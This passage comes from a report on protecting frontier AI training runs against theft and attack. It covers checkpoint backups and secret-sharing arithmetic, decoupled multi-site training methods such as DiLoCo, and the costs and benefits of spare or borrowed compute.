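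The risk of theft depends much more on the number of sites than on the number of files. Ninety daily checkpoints in one vault are hardly more exposed than one, because a thief who gets in will take the newest. Keeping a long history to guard against corruption therefore adds little to the risk of theft, but adding a site to guard against destruction adds much more.

The developer can reduce this conflict by storing shares instead of copies. Mathematical codes can turn a file into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. The data is then lost only if at least two shares are lost, and stolen only if at least two are stolen. Each outcome has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The next table gives the figures for other arrangements, with one share or copy at each site.

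| Arrangement | Storage needed | Chance of losing the data | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Three full copies | 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three shares, all needed | 1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 1.5 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Five shares, any two needed | 2.5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 1.7 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Compared with three full copies, the two-of-three arrangement raises the chance of loss by 2.7 percentage points and cuts the chance of theft by 24.3 points. It is the better choice unless losing the checkpoint would do more than nine times as much harm as its theft, which is rarely the case for a developer that can restart from an older checkpoint at another site. Splitting the checkpoint into five shares, any three of which can restore it, makes both loss and theft less likely than two-of-three does and takes slightly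 more storage. This holds only if the developer can find five sites that don't share an administrator or supplier and wouldn't be caught up in the same war.

### Xing and Levitin's models

Two papers treat the same conflict as a problem of choosing the best number of pieces to split the data into. *Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system* (Xing and Levitin, 2017) considers a customer who rents virtual machines, which are software computers that share physical servers with other customers' machines. The cloud company places the machines at random, so an attacker who also rents some may land on the same server as the customer and get at the data from there. The customer splits the data into blocks and puts them on separate virtual machines. A thief then needs every block, but an attacker can make all the data useless by corrupting just one.

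Suppose the attacker has an independent 10% chance of reaching each block. With two blocks, the chance of theft is 1% and the chance of corruption is 19%. A third block would lower the chance of theft to 0.1% but raise the chance of corruption to 27%. Xing and Levitin look for the number of blocks that makes theft least likely while keeping the chance of corruption below a chosen limit. If the limit is 20%, that number is two in this simplified case.

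They also allow for uncertainty about how many virtual machines the attacker has. If the chance of reaching a block is equally likely to be zero or 20%, the average is still 10%, but the chance of theft with two blocks doubles from 1% to 2%, because an attacker who reaches one block is more likely to be strong enough to reach the other. A customer who plans for the average attacker will therefore overestimate how much splitting helps.

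In *Co-residence based data vulnerability vs. security in cloud computing system*, Levitin, Xing and Dai (2018) add replicas of each block and weigh theft and corruption against the extra cost. An example with five blocks and three replicas of each keeps the 10% chance for each replica and assumes that hashes show which replicas are intact. A thief needs at least one replica of every block, which has a probability of 0.271⁵, or 0.15%. The developer loses the data only if all three replicas of any block fail, which has a probability of 0.5%. Three full copies would take up the same storage but have a 27% chance of theft.

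However, the 15 pieces need to be stored in 15 places that fail independently. If there are only three sites and each holds a replica of every block, a thief who can empty one site gets the whole model, and the chance of theft is back at 27%. Both papers are about attackers who reach one server at a time, not intruders with an administrator's password.

Xing and Levitin also assume that stolen data is useless unless it is complete. This is only roughly true for weights. Researchers have removed some layers from language models and recovered much of the lost performance with a little extra training, so a thief with four blocks out of five might still have something valuable. Encrypting the data before splitting it removes this weakness.

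### Encryption and separate keys

If the developer encrypts its backups, a thief needs both a copy and the key. A key is a few dozen bytes long and the developer rarely needs it, so it is much easier to guard than 14 terabytes of backup data. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three shares can rebuild the key but one alone reveals nothing about it.

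Suppose three people each hold a share of the key, two shares are needed to recover it, and each share has an independent 2% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft. The chance of losing two or more shares is then 0.12%, as is the chance of a thief getting two or more. If there are three encrypted copies of the checkpoint, a thief has a 27% chance of getting at least one, so the chance of a thief getting a readable model is 27% × 0.12%, or about 0.03%. The chance of losing the data, because either the copies or the key are lost, is 0.2%. Both risks are far below the 2.8% of the two-of-three arrangement without encryption. Adding two more copies would raise the chance of a thief getting a readable model to only 0.05%, so a developer that uses encryption can still keep distant copies.

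These figures assume that stealing a copy and stealing the key are independent, which is false if the backup server stores its own key or one administrator can fetch both. Encryption also gives an attacker a quicker way to destroy the backups, since deleting every share of the key makes all the copies unreadable at once. Changing the key after a leak doesn't protect a stolen copy, because the old key still opens it, so the developer has to keep the key secret for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

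None of this protects the weights while the run is using them. Computing on encrypted numbers is possible but far too slow for training, so each chip has to work on the unencrypted values. Some recent chips encrypt data in memory and as it moves between processors, which makes it harder for someone with access to the machine to read it. This does not stop anyone who controls the training software, because that software has to read and save the weights. Systems that copy the run's state into a neighbouring machine's memory at every step create more readable copies in the same cluster unless they encrypt them too.

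If the live cluster has a 10% chance of theft, three unencrypted backups raise the total risk to 34%. Encrypting them lowers it to just over 10%, and deleting them would lower it by only another 0.03 of a percentage point. Once the backups are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, almost all the remaining risk of theft comes from the live cluster.

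## Training one model across several sites

Distant backups preserve a run's progress, but training still stops if an attack destroys the only site with chips. A developer can avoid that by training at several sites at once, as long as the others can continue when one drops out. Newer training methods allow this, unlike ordinary ones, but the published tests used models far smaller than a frontier model.

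### Why distance slows ordinary training

In ordinary training, all copies of the model exchange their results at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per number, each exchange is 2 terabytes. If half the chips are at a second site and a step takes 20 seconds, the link between the sites has to carry 800 gigabits a second in each direction. The 10-gigabit connection that could copy a checkpoint out of a region in three hours would need 27 minutes for each step's exchange.

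A faster link removes the delay, but each step still waits for every site, so losing any one of them stops the run.

The developer could instead let each site send its updates whenever they are ready. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a site may then have calculated its update from weights that are already out of date, and that the accuracy of large models falls quickly once the delay exceeds a few steps. The sites could also train separately for longer and exchange results less often. Their copies of the model then diverge between exchanges, and the method has to combine them without losing what each has learned.

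### DiLoCo and its streaming version

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method of this second kind. It divides the chips into groups called *learners*, each of which trains its own copy of the model.

1. All learners start from the same weights. Each trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, using an ordinary training algorithm (the *inner optimizer*).
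2. Each learner calculates how far its weights have moved since the last exchange.
3. The learners average these movements, and a second algorithm (the *outer optimizer*) uses the average to update the shared weights.
4. Every learner loads the shared weights and starts again.

Suppose one weight starts at 10, and two learners move it to 9.0 and 9.4. Plain averaging would set the weight to 9.2. DiLoCo's outer optimizer has momentum, so it also takes earlier rounds into account. If the weight fell in those rounds too, the optimizer moves it below 9.2. The researchers found that this produced much better models than plain averaging.

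If the learners exchange results every 24 steps, they send a 24th as much data, but they send it all at once and have to wait for it to arrive. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spreads the traffic out by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging each fragment at a different step. The learners continue training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps later. With 24 fragments, the link in the trillion-parameter example would need to carry about 33 gigabits a second instead of 800.

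The learners still have to keep in step with one another, however, so one failed learner can hold up all the rest.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed this last dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google published in April 2026. In their system, no learner waits for another.

1. After each step, a learner reports how many steps it has taken, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it has processed, since it last received each fragment.
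2. A central program, the *synchronizer*, handles one of the 24 fragments at each step. It waits until a minimum number of learners, the *quorum*, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was one.
3. If there is time to spare, the synchronizer waits a little longer so that more learners can take part. This is the *grace window*.
4. The synchronizer collects the fragment from the learners that reported, combines their versions and applies the outer optimizer.
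5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which replace their own version and carry on. A learner that was down for a short time catches up in the same way.

The grace window uses time that would otherwise be idle. If a step takes 20 seconds and the learners are due to receive the new fragment two steps later, the synchronizer has 40 seconds. If it needs 5 seconds to reach the quorum and 15 to combine and send the fragment, it can spend most of the remaining 20 seconds waiting for slower learners.

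This short wait had a large effect in a test with eight learners on two types of chip. Waiting for all eight gave an average score of 37.6 on image tasks, but goodput (the share of cluster time spent on useful training) was only 84%. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100% but the score fell to 25.7. Adding the window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100%.

When the synchronizer combines fragments, it gives each learner the weight

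tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that takes the same number of steps as the others but uses half as much data counts a quarter as much as each of them.

A further correction stops the update from shrinking as the number of learners grows. Douillard and colleagues found that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out when averaged. If the changes are equally large, their average is smaller than each one by about the square root of the number of learners, so with 16 learners it is about a quarter as large. For most of the model, the synchronizer corrects this by averaging the size and direction of the changes separately.

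### Testing the system with simulated failures

Software companies use *chaos engineering*, in which engineers cause failures on purpose to see how a system responds. In a similar test, Douillard and colleagues simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips and applied them to training runs of small models on roughly a thousand real chips. Each simulated chip failed once a year on average, so the largest cluster had a failure every 13 seconds. Each failure removed a group of chips, which came back after a random delay. An *elastic* run continues with fewer chips after a short pause to reorganise. The table shows the resulting goodput.

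| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The right-hand column is the most striking, but it describes a far less reliable cluster than any developer is likely to run soon. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio now has one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, or about one every six years for each GPU. At its planned size of a million GPUs, it would have an interruption roughly every three minutes, close to the rate in the simulation's 150,000-chip column. The relevant gain is therefore from 88% to 99%, which would shorten a run that needs 90 days of useful training from 102 days to 91.

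Eleven days is still a large saving, but a developer doesn't need several sites to get it. The saving comes from decoupling the learners, so sixteen of them in one building would do just as well against random faults.

### Does the model learn as well?

The main quality test used a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Ordinary training without failures scored 70.1 on text tasks and 58.7 on image tasks. Decoupled DiLoCo, with eight learners and the failures of a 1.2-million-chip system, scored 69.8 and 58.6. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in these tests, it did slightly better than ordinary training on text and slightly worse on images. After further training, the 5-billion-parameter model trained through failures scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on a knowledge test (18.3 against 21.4) and higher on school mathematics (28.7 against 23.8).

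These comparisons used eight learners, but reaching 86% goodput takes 16. Quality fell a little with 16 learners. In a test on a small model without failures, the image score was 33.6, compared with 37.6 for eight. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more data to narrow the gap, and in their tests more data helped the eight-learner version catch up with ordinary training. But training Llama 3, a 2024 model, took more than a thousand times as much computation as the 5-billion-parameter test, so a frontier developer would be extrapolating a long way.

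The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with its eight learners spread across four parts of the United States. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the speed of the links as 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which is available in some office buildings. Training ran about as fast as in a single data centre, while ordinary training over the same links was at least 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning an ordinary run across several sites would arrange more bandwidth first.

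### When a site doesn't come back

The simulated failures were random and temporary, whereas an attacker who destroys a site removes a whole learner for months. The design should handle this, because nothing in it waits for the missing learner, but the experiments did not include such a loss.

Even if training across sites works perfectly, losing a site leaves the run with fewer chips. In this report's first example, an attack on day 60 destroyed a quarter of the chips and delayed the run by 12 days and 8 hours. If those chips had formed one of four learners at separate sites, the other three would have continued without a restart, and the delay would have been 10 days, all of it from missing capacity.

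The lost learner also had its own share of the training data, so the run needs a record of which parts it had finished. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a run across three supercomputers that handled this by assigning each site small blocks of data and reclaiming unfinished blocks when a site left. Sites left four times, and the system reclaimed 1.2% of the blocks. No block was lost or served twice.

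The synchronizer is a more serious concern, because there is only one. It runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips, and has one part for each learner. When a learner goes down, its part of the synchronizer stays up and gives it a weight of zero until it returns. A fire could destroy a learner and its part of the synchronizer if they were in the same building, and the simulation did not include that case. The paper describes no standby synchronizer. If the synchronizer failed, the learners could continue separately for a while, but their copies of the model would drift apart and the run would probably have to return to a checkpoint.

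To save a consistent checkpoint when every learner is at a different step, the synchronizer saves its own state and marks its next messages. Each learner saves its state when it sees the mark, and the synchronizer also stores any messages still in transit. The whole system can restart from these files. A failed learner is left out of the checkpoint and copies its state from a healthy learner after the restart. A developer relying on this system should keep a full set of the files away from the synchronizer and rehearse starting a new synchronizer at another site.

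A repaired or new learner joins in a similar way. It copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, stores the updates that arrive in the meantime and then applies them. The system limits this to 24 steps, or 8 minutes if a step takes 20 seconds. To copy the 14 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in that time, the link would have to carry about 230 gigabits a second, seven times as much as the regular exchanges need. On a slower link, the other learners would have to wait, or the developer would have to accept a learner that starts further out of date. A developer that hopes to add a replacement site mid-run should therefore plan enough network capacity for this copy.

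Some weaknesses affect every site, however far apart the sites are. All the learners run the same software under the same management system, so a faulty update or a stolen administrator account could stop them all. Corruption also spreads between sites because the synchronizer mixes each learner's weights into the shared model. Damage at one site could reach every fragment at every other site within 24 steps. The synchronizer can record the order of events, which allows engineers to repeat part of the run and get identical results. They need this record to check for tampering by replay, because the outcome depends on which learner reports first.

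### How far developers have gone

Large developers already train across buildings and regions. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronous training across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same year that it had trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could work on the same job. Developers spread training across sites mainly because of electricity. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres.

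This kind of dispersal doesn't make a run much safer. Lee and colleagues say that all of Prometheus's GPUs will work "in lockstep". Lorica (2026), in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, adds that the network between its buildings spans more than 100 kilometres and depends on extremely fast dedicated connections. An attacker could therefore stop training by destroying one building or cutting enough cables, although the developer could restart in the remaining buildings.

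Looser training over long distances has so far involved smaller models. Lorica's largest example is a model with about 32 billion parameters, which Core Automation trained at sites in the United States and Asia over a 25-gigabit connection. The company reported slightly better results than its baseline. Photon, an earlier project, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters at up to five sites on different continents, but *Accelerating Sharded Data Parallelism at Scale with Federated Learning* (2026) notes that each site had no more than two GPUs.

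The run across three supercomputers went less well, with its small model reaching a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for training in one place. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sites exchanged results only every 1,000 steps, compared with every 24 for Decoupled DiLoCo. This kept the time lost to communication at 6% but gave the copies of the model much longer to drift apart. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* concludes that training across sites is currently useful for pooling scattered computing time but does not yet compete with a central cluster on quality.

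Avraham and colleagues' system, Agora, goes furthest in letting participants come and go. Volunteers with mostly consumer GPUs and internet connections trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model still came close to a centrally trained one. The run was 63% as efficient as a central cluster. In smaller experiments, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the exchanges, and it recovered once the system removed the failing ones.

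Agora shows that a run can survive machines constantly leaving, at least at this size. It also shows how hard it is to remove every central part. A single program admits all new machines, and the company behind the project stores the checkpoints. Either might be easier for an attacker to disable than 330 scattered computers.

### What dispersal costs

A developer with four sites instead of one has to pay for four sets of guards, technicians and emergency plans. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so if each site has ten such posts, three extra sites need 150 more people. At $150,000 each a year, they would cost about $5.6 million over a 90-day run. That is less than one day of computing in Anthropic's final runs, estimated earlier at $7 million. Each site also runs a complete, readable copy of the model, so every added site increases the risk of theft.

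Power can be harder to arrange. Lorica describes a simulation of San Francisco in which two AI sites totalling only 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. Lorica also describes a modelled 25-megawatt site near Houston that had spare capacity at night but almost none on summer afternoons. Small sites may also need their own generators, permits and noise controls, so building many of them to avoid the delays of one large site could cause more delays instead.

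The extra training time is the least certain of the drawbacks. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) says that nobody knows the exact overhead at frontier scale. Its simulator-based calculations suggest that the overhead is trivial unless a run combines many sites with little memory and slow links. Even a small overhead matters, though, because it slows every run, whether or not anyone attacks.

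This example uses invented numbers to compare that overhead with the benefit. The defender has $40 million for protection and the attacker has $10 million. The defender can keep all the chips at one protected site, or put a quarter of them at each of four sites and divide the money equally. The attacker strikes at a random moment in a 90-day run and divides its money to cause the longest average delay. The simple contest formula gives the chance that the attack destroys each site. Training at four sites takes 3% longer, or 2.7 days. The example assumes that the checkpoints survive and leaves out restart times.

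| Time to replace lost chips | Average delay per attack, one site | Average delay per attack, four sites | Chance of an attack needed to justify four sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 12 days | 9.6 days | never justified |
| 120 days | 24 days | 14.4 days | 28% |
| 365 days | 73 days | 17.1 days | 5% |

In every case, the attacker destroys 20% of the chips on average. Dispersal helps most when chips are slow to replace, as it did in the earlier comparison of one site with five. The result also depends on how much dispersal slows training. If using four sites slowed it by only 1%, the chance of attack needed in the middle row would fall from 28% to 9%. A weakness shared by all four sites would raise the chance needed.

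Building extra sites purely for defence is therefore a poor use of money for a developer that expects to replace its chips quickly and thinks an attack is unlikely. But a developer that already has several sites because no single one could supply enough power has paid for the buildings, staff and links, and losing one site could stop the others. Decoupling the learners would remove much of that risk and add little beyond the training overhead, provided the method works as well on a frontier model as it has on small ones.

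## Buying or borrowing spare compute

Even a complete set of checkpoints is useless without chips to load it on, and the lack of chips was the main problem after the Daejeon fire. Training at several sites lets a run survive the loss of one, but the remaining sites then have to do that site's share of the work. To make up the lost time, the developer needs spare compute. It can keep chips idle, take them from its own experiments or customers, rent them, or share a reserve with other developers.

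### What a lost site costs

Suppose a 90-day run uses four equal sites and loses one on day 45. The other three together work at three quarters of the original speed, so the remaining 45 days of work take 60 days and the run finishes 15 days late. That is also the average delay if the loss comes at a random moment. An idle fifth site that already holds a recent checkpoint would remove almost all of the delay, but it would require 25% more capacity.

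If the run had used only one site and an attack destroyed it, training would stop until the developer repaired the site or found other chips, so each day of waiting would delay the run by a full day. With four sites, losing one delays the run by only a quarter of a day for each day of waiting, but replacements have to arrive within 60 days to help at all.

### How long replacements take

New equipment rarely arrives that fast. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports the waits for Nvidia's flagship B300 chip and for the GB300, which comes in rack-sized systems. Power Magazine gives average waits for transformers from a 2025 survey, and pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts on the longest transformer waits. Turbines matter to developers that generate their own electricity. The turbine figures come from Noble (*5 year waits and rising costs*), who manages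 gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute.

| Equipment | Wait for a new order |
|---|---|
| GB300 systems | 14 to 26 weeks |
| B300 chips | 26 to 40 weeks |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average in 2025, up to four years for large units in 2026 |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18 to 36 months |
| Large gas turbines | more than five years |

Other reports describe similar waits for gas turbines. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that the company is taking reservations for 2031, and S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) describes five-year waits.

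In the four-site example, even the fastest GB300 delivery would arrive 98 days after the loss, when the run had finished. In the single-site example, the delay depends on which essential part takes longest to replace. It may be six months for chips if the building and its power supply survive, but could be more than two years if the only transformer burns, although a developer would presumably have moved the run elsewhere by then. Amazon was still repairing some of its Gulf data centres more than six months after the strikes.

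These waits apply to new orders. Faisal adds that the longer waits have had little effect on existing ones, so a developer expecting chips for its next cluster could use them for the damaged run instead.

Spare parts that take a long time to obtain can be worth far more than their price. Suppose a $5 million transformer carries all of a site's power and has a 1% chance of being destroyed during the run. If it were destroyed, working around the loss would take 100 days longer than installing a stored spare. If each day of delay costs $50 million, the spare saves $50 million on average, ten times its price.

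### When an idle spare pays

The same reasoning gives a rule for chips. Holding an idle spare is worthwhile if

probability of loss × days saved × value of a day > carrying cost

The carrying cost is what the developer pays to keep the spare ready, whether or not an attack comes. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent of a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, a run on 25,000 of them would cost $6.5 million a day, close to the earlier estimate for Anthropic's final runs. Keeping a fifth site of 6,250 chips idle for 90 days would cost $147 million.

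Suppose the chance of losing one site during the run is 5% and each day of delay costs $50 million, a little over a quarter of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The expected benefit of the idle site is then 5% × 15 days × $50 million per day, or $37.5 million. The idle site costs four times that, so it would be worth the money only if the chance of losing a site were at least about 20%.

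A spare site can be worth its cost for a single-site run. Suppose the run has all 25,000 chips in one place and replacements take 26 weeks, or 182 days. An idle site half that size would finish the remaining work at half speed, which would cut the average delay from 182 days to 45. The benefit is 5% × 137 days × $50 million per day, or $343 million, and the cost is $293 million.

Doubling the spare to full size would cost another $293 million and save only the last 45 days, worth $113 million. The developer should therefore apply the rule to each addition separately.

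The standby machines that clusters keep for ordinary faults are too few to substitute for bought or borrowed compute. ByteDance's standby pool equals about 0.4% of the machines in a job, whereas the fifth site adds 25%. Ordinary faults use up such a small pool faster when more of them need new hardware. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the software could fix 73% of failures, compared with 22.7% at ByteDance.

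### Putting the spare to work

A developer with a fifth site could train on all five and finish the run in 72 days instead of 90. If it lost one halfway through, on day 36, the other four would finish on day 81, nine days earlier than if the fifth site had been kept idle. Even if the developer lost a site on the first day, the run would take no more than 90 days.

Keeping a spare idle therefore makes sense only if it can't speed up the run, for instance because the link to it is too slow. Even then, the developer can run experiments on it until the spare is needed.

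The next table compares five ways to replace the 6,250 lost chips, assuming the same 5% chance of loss. An option is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected benefit of $37.5 million, or slightly less than that if the chips take several days to arrive. The times are rough assumptions.

| Source of chips | Average cost per run | Time until ready | Do the chips and network suit the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
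| Idle fifth site | $147 million | hours | yes, if built for it |
| Experiments | $4 million | a day | usually, if they are in one place |
| Customer service | $18 million | several days | often not, because the network is slower |
| Cloud contract with priority | $33 million | three days | only if the contract specifies both |
| Reserve shared by five developers | $29 million | several days | not for every developer |

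Borrowing chips from the developer's own experiments is the cheapest source of spare compute, because the experiments are interrupted only after an attack. Using 6,250 chips for 45 days costs about $73 million at market rents, so if there is a 5% chance of needing them, the expected cost is less than $4 million. If the delayed experiments were worth three times the rent, the expected cost would be $11 million.

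A developer may have fewer R&D chips to borrow during a run than the annual figures suggest. OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024. If a single 90-day run accounted for all of that, it would use about 40% of the R&D compute while it lasted. Replacing a quarter of the run's chips would take a sixth of the remaining R&D chips, and replacing all of them would take two thirds. A developer should decide before the run which experiments to stop, and check that the chips running them share a fast enough network.

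Diverting chips that serve customers costs more than diverting chips from experiments. If a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went on serving customers, each dollar spent that way brought in about $5 of revenue. Diverting 6,250 busy chips for 45 days could therefore lose $366 million in sales. That is less than the $750 million that 15 days of delay would cost, so using these chips is a reasonable second choice when experiments can't supply enough.

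The developer could also rent chips to serve its customers and move its own chips back to training. SpaceX is already trying to do this, though it has not been attacked. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Elon Musk wants to rent chips to run the company's Grok model so that SpaceX can use its Colossus 2 data centre mainly for training. Serving customers needs a less demanding network than training does, so smaller rented clusters would be useful. But Musk will take only GB300s that are already running, from suppliers with good software support and physical security. After an attack, a developer would be competing with buyers like SpaceX for the same chips.

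### Renting chips and reserving them

For most of 2026, renting a large cluster for a few months was nearly impossible. Contracts shorter than three years had almost disappeared because AI developers and cloud companies had locked up new capacity for as long as five years, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by 凤凰网. The market has since loosened: in early December a buyer could book 20,000 GB300s starting in February, and rents for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in November.

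In the four-site example, waiting eight weeks for rented chips would still leave a delay of 14 days, so renting would save one day. In the single-site example, renting would save 126 days compared with waiting 26 weeks for new chips. Much of the new supply comes with contracts of one to three years, and a year's rent for 25,000 chips at the B300 price is about $2.4 billion. But the 126 days saved are worth $6.3 billion at $50 million each, and the developer could keep using the chips after the run.

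Reports differ on how long the looser market will last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) that SpaceX has cut rental prices on small clusters by up to about 35%. But Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that production of Nvidia's chips and systems could fall $100 billion short of demand next year.

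Part of the explanation may be that small and large clusters have become separate markets. Musk says rents are falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, and still rising for large, well-connected ones. He has an interest in saying this because SpaceX rents out chips, but SpaceX's price cuts were also on small clusters. The price of a small cluster is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a spare training site. Even if a 35% price cut applied to the idle fifth site, the chance of loss needed to justify the site would fall only from about 20% to 13%.

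A contract signed before the run can shorten the wait. Cloud companies already rent out some machines at a discount on condition that they can take them back at short notice. A developer could pay for the right to use those machines after an attack, while other customers use them until then. If this right costs 20% of the normal rent, the fee for 6,250 chips over 90 days is $29 million. Rent after an attack adds an average of $3.5 million. Chips that arrive within three days would save 14.25 of the 15 days, worth $35.6 million on average, so the contract is barely worthwhile.

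That calculation depends on the fee and on whether the cloud company can deliver. The contract should name the type of chip, how many must share one fast network, and the delivery deadline. It should also say how many other customers have a right to the same machines.

### Sharing a reserve

A government or a group of developers could keep one shared spare site. If five developers split the $147 million site equally, each would pay $29 million. If each had an independent 5% chance of needing it, a developer that needed it would face a 19% chance that at least one of the other four did too. If a developer got nothing in those cases, its average benefit would be $30.5 million, just above its $29 million share.

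However, a single attack could hit all five developers at once. If they then divided the chips equally, each would get 1,250, which would shorten the delay by less than four days instead of 15. If half of the losses came from such attacks, the average benefit would fall to $23 million at most, and the reserve would no longer be worth its cost. The same problem affects a cloud company that sells several customers priority over the same machines.

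Sharing compute therefore works better after a fire or isolated sabotage than in a war. After a large attack, a government would also have to decide who gets the chips first and how to rebuild the rest.

Public research supercomputers are an obvious candidate for a national reserve, but many are busy. Xie and colleagues describe over-committed American machines where a failed job has to rejoin a crowded queue. A reserve on such machines would need a rule that lets the damaged run go first.

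Reserve chips also become outdated quickly. Anthropic is reportedly giving up about 50,000 rented H200s, which are a generation older than the B300. Chips like these could make a cheap reserve, but a run would need more of them to train at the same speed. A developer whose software works only on Google's chips couldn't use them without a lot of rewriting.

### When the spare fails too

A spare in the next building may depend on the same substation as the main site. The half-size spare for the single-site run had an expected benefit of $343 million and cost $293 million. If more than about one in seven of the losses also disabled the spare, it would cost more than it was worth. Before paying for such a spare, the developer should trace its power, cooling water and network connections back to where they separate from the main site's.

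Buying replacements from several server companies may not help much either, because many of them use Nvidia's chips. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production, with the extra supply due in 2027 and 2028. Damage to one important factory could delay every seller's deliveries at once. Chips already running elsewhere avoid this problem, so borrowing compute from experiments remains a better option than ordering new hardware.

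## Deciding what needs protection whatever the backups

Spare chips, distant copies and quick restarts shorten delays. They don't help against other losses, such as theft of the model, and they stop working if an attack disables the systems engineers need for recovery. A developer has to protect against both, however good its backups are.

### Losses that no backup repairs

Encrypted backups add very little to the risk of theft, as calculated earlier, so protection against theft belongs mainly around the live cluster.

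A thief can also take the methods behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that these methods are spread over code, documents, experiments and people's memories, and that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rival with the methods still needs chips and months of training, so the theft may shorten a developer's lead without ending it.

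Old checkpoints also don't help against corruption that the developer never finds. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call reliable detection of malicious training data an open research problem and consider today's best methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Training results are also hard to predict even without faults, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so a disappointing model is weak evidence of tampering. The developer therefore has to keep bad data and code out. The draft SL5 standard requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate area until it passes screening, and allows only tested and cryptographically signed code to run where it can reach the weights.

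The delay formula has no term for deaths, so it would count a technician's death only as the weeks needed to hire a replacement. That is the wrong way to decide how much to spend on a shelter. A developer should set a minimum standard for staff safety before it compares plans. Dispersal can make this standard harder to meet, because four sites with ten posts each, as assumed earlier, have 40 people on duty at any moment instead of ten. Recovery plans also shouldn't depend on sending repair crews into a site that may be hit again. Staff need shelters, warnings and remote operation to protect them, since training a second person for every recovery task only preserves the knowledge.

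### Systems that recovery depends on

An AI developer's recovery depends on a few systems like the login servers that Maersk almost lost in 2017.

| Shared system | Effect of losing it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system, which controls logins | engineers can't reach the machines they need to restore | an offline copy and separate emergency accounts |
| Decryption keys | every encrypted backup becomes unreadable | shares of the key held in different places |
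| Backup control | an intruder can delete copies, or staff can't retrieve them | separate administrators and time locks |
| Synchronizer, in a run across several sites | the sites' copies of the model drift apart | saved state elsewhere and a rehearsed replacement |

These systems are small, but they can greatly affect how late a run finishes. In the earlier example of an attack that destroys a quarter of the chips on day 60, the run finishes 12 days late if a recent checkpoint is usable and 92 days late if none is. If there is a 20% chance that the attack also makes all the checkpoints unusable, the average delay is 28 days. Cutting that chance to 5% lowers the average to 16 days. The 12 days saved are more than the developer would gain by replacing all the destroyed chips at once, and saving them requires protecting a few servers and accounts rather than a building full of processors.

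### How the cost of protection grows

Stopping each additional attack gets more expensive as a developer adds protection. Suppose 100 attacks arrive, each layer of security stops half of those that reach it, and each layer costs twice as much as the one before. The first layer stops 50 attacks for $1 million. The fourth stops about six for $8 million, which is 64 times as much per attack stopped.

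Some costs also recur at every site, whatever its size, which favours putting chips at fewer sites. A site with 1,000 chips needs guards, staff vetting and round-the-clock alarm monitoring, just as a site with 100,000 does.

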